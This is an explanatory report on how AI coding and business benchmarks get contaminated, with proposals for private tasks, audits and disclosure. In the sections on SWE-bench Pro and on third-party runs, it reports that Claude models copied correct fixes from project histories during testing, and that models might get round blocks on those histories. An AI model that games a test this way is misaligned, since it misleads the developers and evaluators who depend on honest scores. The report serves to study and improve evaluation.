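No single design keeps a test valid, because each blocks some routes of contamination and leaves others open. The strongest protection combines private tasks, regular replacement and an outside body that runs the models. But keeping tasks private also hides their flaws. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) that about 30 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. It could check them only because Scale AI, which owns the test, had published them.

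| Design | Blocks | Leaves open | Main cost | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company code | Direct and most derivative contamination | Distributional and acquired; derivative if the company sells its code again | Buying the code and preparing it | Any way to check the tasks |
| Licensed teaching cases | Most copying from the open web | Purchased copies, reworded answers and news about the same companies | Licences | Free access to the cases and answers |
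| Tasks replaced regularly | Direct, derivative and temporal, if all the material is newer than the model's training data | Distributional and acquired | Constant task-writing | Easy comparison between editions |
| New tasks with solutions written for the test | Direct and derivative, at first | Distributional; direct once the tasks are public | Expert time, so there are few tasks | Little, if the owner publishes them |
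| Runs by a third party | Selective reporting; acquired, if the tester isolates the model | Everything that happens in training | Computing and staff | Little, if the tester publishes its set-up |

### Private code in SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 software tasks in three sets. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects, and 858 held-out tasks come from 12 others. The remaining 276 come from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from startups.

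All the open-source projects use copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect commercial developers to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The licences are a deterrent, but they don't stop anyone from downloading the code. *AgentSeal*, an audit of the public set, found that 12 tasks had content overlapping with a training corpus. It also found the fixes for about 75 per cent of the tasks in the projects' current public code, which shows only that a developer could have trained on them. *AgentSeal* warns against combining these two kinds of evidence into one number.

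The startup code is much harder to obtain, and models do worse on it. The two oldest results below come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The others come from a September 2026 copy of Scale's results made by Morph, which sells coding tools. They cover the four models that Scale ran with the same software on both sets.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
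| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |

For the four newer models, the margin of error on the drop is 6 or 7 points, so chance could explain the result for Claude Opus 4.6 but probably not for the others.

Some larger drops mean less. GPT-5 scores 41.8 per cent in Scale's current public ranking and still 14.9 per cent in its private one, an apparent drop of 27 points. But the same model had earlier scored 23.1 per cent on the public tasks. Scale now allows most models 250 turns with no spending limit, and allowed some earlier ones only 50 turns, which probably explains most of the rise.

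Even a fair comparison doesn't prove contamination, because the private code may be harder. But difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 lost 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. That gap could come from training on the public projects or from differences in how well each model handles particular programming languages. The 858 held-out tasks would make a better comparison because Scale built them to mirror the public ones, but Scale Labs says it won't put those results on its public leaderboards. The held-out projects are also open source, so a model may have trained on their code even if nobody has leaked the tasks.

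Testing can also expose private tasks. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, Scale has to send the startup's code there to test it. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the code, but outsiders can't verify compliance.

### Where the claim of 12 per cent contamination came from

MindStudio misdescribes the evidence in a widely repeated criticism of SWE-bench Pro, that roughly 12 per cent of its tasks were in the training data of models like Claude Opus. The figure comes from a May 2026 audit by Datacurve, a company with a competing test, but the audit did not find that the tasks were in the training data.

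According to VentureBeat, the software containers for SWE-bench Pro included each project's full history, including the correct fix. In more than 12 per cent of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix and copied it. This is acquired contamination, and it doesn't show that either model was trained on the task. Replacing every task wouldn't prevent it if the new containers also included the answers.

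Other counts are higher. According to Morph, a report to the maintainers of the testing software found copying in 21 of 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. In a conference talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), a Datacurve speaker put the rate of attempts to use the history at 25 per cent for Opus 4.6, 18 per cent for Opus 4.7 and zero for GPT models. These figures may include failed attempts, and the speaker didn't give exact denominators.

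This makes the public and private scores harder to compare. If the startup containers also included their history, Claude could have copied fixes there too, which would help explain its small drop. Scale hasn't said whether it used the repaired software for those results.

The evidence of training contamination is weaker. When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, no model had reproduced a complete fix from it word for word.

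### Licensed business cases

A business-school case describes a decision facing a company and asks students what the company should do. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) turned 238 licensed cases into 615 questions and wrote rubrics from the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4 per cent of the available credit but met every criterion on only 49.6 per cent of questions.

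Patel and colleagues found no word-for-word copies of the cases in common training collections, which makes simple memorisation less likely. But they acknowledge that they can't search developers' proprietary data, which could include cases a developer bought from a publisher. A search for exact wording would also miss a student's essay that answers the same question in different words.

It also cannot show whether a model already knows the company. One question requires a valuation of a luxury carmaker at its public offering. A model that has read newspaper coverage of the offering may know how the share price moved, even if it has never seen the case. This is called derivative contamination, and it may have affected the results. In finance, models averaged 85.9 per cent on questions about real companies and 70.9 per cent on questions about fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that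 public filings and press reports helped.

The fictional finance questions may also have been harder. In six of nine disciplines, models did at least as well on fictional companies as on real ones, so knowledge of real companies doesn't seem to inflate the whole score. A tester could change the carmaker's name and figures and check whether the models' valuations get worse.

Licensing keeps a test less secret than Scale's approach does, because a researcher who buys the same cases could rebuild much of the test. A developer could buy them too, and a publisher that licenses cases for testing might later license them for training.

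### Replacing the tasks

Tests of programming ability can easily get new tasks because programmers fix bugs every day. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes SWE-rebench, which automatically collects fresh tasks from GitHub and keeps the projects used for testing separate from those used for training. A new fix can still resemble thousands that a model has trained on, and automatic collection is likely to include some badly specified tasks.

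DeepSWE, Datacurve's test, uses 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch. According to Epoch AI, nobody has merged the solutions into the public projects, and models work without internet access. Models therefore can't learn the solutions from the projects' public code or look them up online during the test. The drawback is that a test this small gives imprecise scores. With one attempt per task, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

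Office tasks cost more to replace. Suppose a new GDPval task takes 12 hours of expert time, seven to produce the deliverable and five for reviews. At OpenAI's minimum rate of $40 an hour, replacing the 220 public tasks would cost about $106,000, and writing the requests and rubrics would add to that. Each new edition may also be harder or easier than the last. The test's owner can correct for this by running several older models on both editions, or by keeping some old tasks in the new one.

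Even perfectly secret tasks need replacing eventually. Esposito and Zhang express a task's ability to tell leading models apart as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the task's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models, and φ is highest when the two match. The exposure z runs from 0 for a task that developers couldn't have anticipated to 1 for one that is completely familiar. Secrecy keeps z low but doesn't affect c. Even a private memo task no longer helps a food company choose between the leading models once they all complete it perfectly.

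### Tests that a third party runs

Developers usually run tests on their own models. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* listed 32 scores, all reported by developers and none verified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran models itself for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, using the same simple software to test each one on the 731 public tasks.

OpenAI had reported 54.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, but CAIS got 38.3. When CAIS switched to OpenAI's own coding software, Codex, the score rose to 50.7, so the choice of software accounts for about 12 of the 16 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 per cent in the CAIS test, slightly more than the 53.4 Anthropic had reported. These results show that a ranking can change when every model has to use the same tools, but they aren't evidence that developers invent their scores.

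CAIS also found that models could read fixes in the project history or download them from GitHub. It hid the history and blocked the main GitHub addresses, but warned that more capable models might find other ways to get the fixes. Running the test independently did not stop models from using what they had already learned in training.

Independence costs money. The large evaluation behind Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a compact test drawn from many others, used more than $300,000 of computing. Independence is also a matter of degree. CAIS, for example, isn't fully independent of Scale AI, the owner of SWE-bench Pro, because they made the Remote Labor Index together.

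### Secrecy protects faulty tasks too

OpenAI's July audit began with an automated review that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. In one task, the instructions ask for a single space before a piece of text but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

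Some faults lower scores and others raise them. By the engineers' count, the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was that the checks were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Most of the other faults make a correct fix fail. They affect roughly a quarter of the test, so a model with no luck or inside knowledge should score about 75 per cent at most. The best score by then was 80.3 per cent. Lucky guesses, copied fixes or earlier exposure to the tasks could account for the excess. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test.

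Other people found faults because they could see the tasks. Morph lists one report of a task whose written requirement contradicts its test, and another of a time limit that silently marked slow but correct solutions as failures. A team that had solved 570 of the 731 tasks asked Scale not to publish its score. The team said it had rewritten some solutions after they failed, and that 371 of its entries contained traces of later public code or public tests.

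Scale released a second version on 22 September with 642 public tasks. Models now work offline, and grading runs in a fresh sandbox. The new version has 89 fewer tasks, but OpenAI considered 200 or more broken, so Scale must have repaired many of the others or disagreed that they were broken. Scale reports that its reference solutions pass all 642 tasks. That shows that each task accepts at least one correct answer, but a good solution written differently might still fail.

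Nobody outside Scale can make the same checks on the 276 private tasks. If those tasks have more faults than the public ones, that alone could lower the private scores. Readers might then mistake the gap in scores for evidence that models had memorised the public set.

Esposito and Zhang propose keeping current tasks secret but publishing how the owner chooses experts, reviews tasks and grades answers. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have exposed the mismatched spaces in SWE-bench Pro. Deng and colleagues published that test's procedure in detail, and it included a human check of every test.

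### Checking tasks without publishing them

A test's owner can publish tasks after retiring them. Outsiders can then look for faults in them and estimate how many faults the current tasks have. The owner has to choose the retired tasks at random, because otherwise it could release only the good ones. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of every task at the start, which would let readers confirm later that nobody had changed the wording.

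Developers still learn what the test looks like from retired tasks, so this method gives up some protection against distributional contamination. It also doesn't suit confidential material. Deng and colleagues say Scale can't release the startup code for legal reasons, and the food company's supplier prices may stay sensitive long after the test ends.

For those tasks, the better answer is an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and publishes only the results. The auditor could check a random sample. If 30 of 100 sampled tasks had serious faults, the rate for a large test would probably be between 21 and 39 per cent. The audit would cost $50,000 if five engineers each spent an hour on every sampled task at $100 an hour. Somebody other than the test's owner should choose the auditor, and the auditor shouldn't work for any developer whose models are tested.

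It isn't obvious who would pay for sound tests. Esposito and Zhang argue that private owners invest too little in them because most of the benefit goes to other people. For example, the food company uses the score without paying for it. That part of their argument is convincing, but their evidence that expert task-writers are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies them.

Auditors would also need to know where each task came from. For the packaging memo, a useful record would include:

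- the source of the files, and every other buyer of the same archive
- the writer, under a code number, with the dates and clients of any training tasks they have written
- any model that helped write the request or the rubric
- everyone who has opened the task, and every outside server that has received it

Such a record could show that the analyst wrote forty training tasks for a developer the month before writing the test. An auditor would then know which tasks to compare, though the record alone wouldn't prove that the developer's model had an advantage. The owner should keep the full record private, since a list of past employers could identify both the analyst and the food company. Instead, the owner should publish totals, such as the share of test tasks written by people who also write training tasks.

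### When one company does everything

OpenAI built GDPval, collects professional files for both training and evaluation, and reports its own models' scores. It could therefore favour its own models without anyone intending to cheat, for example by choosing occupations that suit them or by using private tasks to decide which version to release. Public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI has done this, and the best model in the first GDPval results came from Anthropic.

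Scale AI has a different conflict of interest, because it sells training data, owns SWE-bench Pro and ranks its customers' models. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale's rankings in September 2026. Outsiders can check Meta's result on the 731 public tasks by rerunning them, but they have to trust Scale about the private tasks, which are supposed to be the better evidence.

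People who audit tests can also have a stake in the results. OpenAI published its criticism of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July, the day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 64.6 per cent on the test and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 80 per cent, so OpenAI had a reason to dislike the test, but readers can inspect the public tasks and decide for themselves. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from project histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

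A company that trains a model and also builds and runs the test could make its score much easier to judge by disclosing how it did so. It should say which staff can open the private tasks and whether any of them work on training. It should name its task suppliers and say whether the same experts wrote both the training tasks and the test tasks. It should also report separate scores for the public and private sets, how many model versions it tried, and the results of any search for the test tasks in its training data.

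Angulo and colleagues offer a shorter, four-field form that any developer could attach to a score. It lists which groups of tasks the score covers, what attempts and tools the model had, what the developer did about each kind of contamination, and whether anyone has repeated the test with regenerated tasks.

Few developers disclose this much. Only about 13 per cent of the documents that Angulo and colleagues audited reported the attempts, time or computing the model had. Some developers do better on particular points. Cognition, for example, says in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its training tasks share no code repositories with SWE-bench Pro. An auditor could check this claim, though it doesn't cover whatever the underlying model had learned earlier.

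### A checklist for reading a score

A missing answer to one of these questions doesn't mean that the developer cheated, but it limits what a reader can conclude.

1. Which version of the test and which set of tasks does the score cover? In autumn 2026, 51.5, 61.5 and 89.9 per cent were all described as the best score on SWE-bench Pro.
2. Who wrote the tasks, who ran the model, and do they have a financial interest in the result?
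3. Did the developer buy similar work for training, and did any of the same people write it?
4. How did the developer search its training data, and would that search find reworded copies?
5. Could the model reach the answers during the test, and did anyone read the records of its runs?
6. How many attempts, how much time and what software did the model have?
7. Has an outsider checked a random sample of the tasks for faults?
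8. Does the score include ties or partial credit, and how large is the margin of error?
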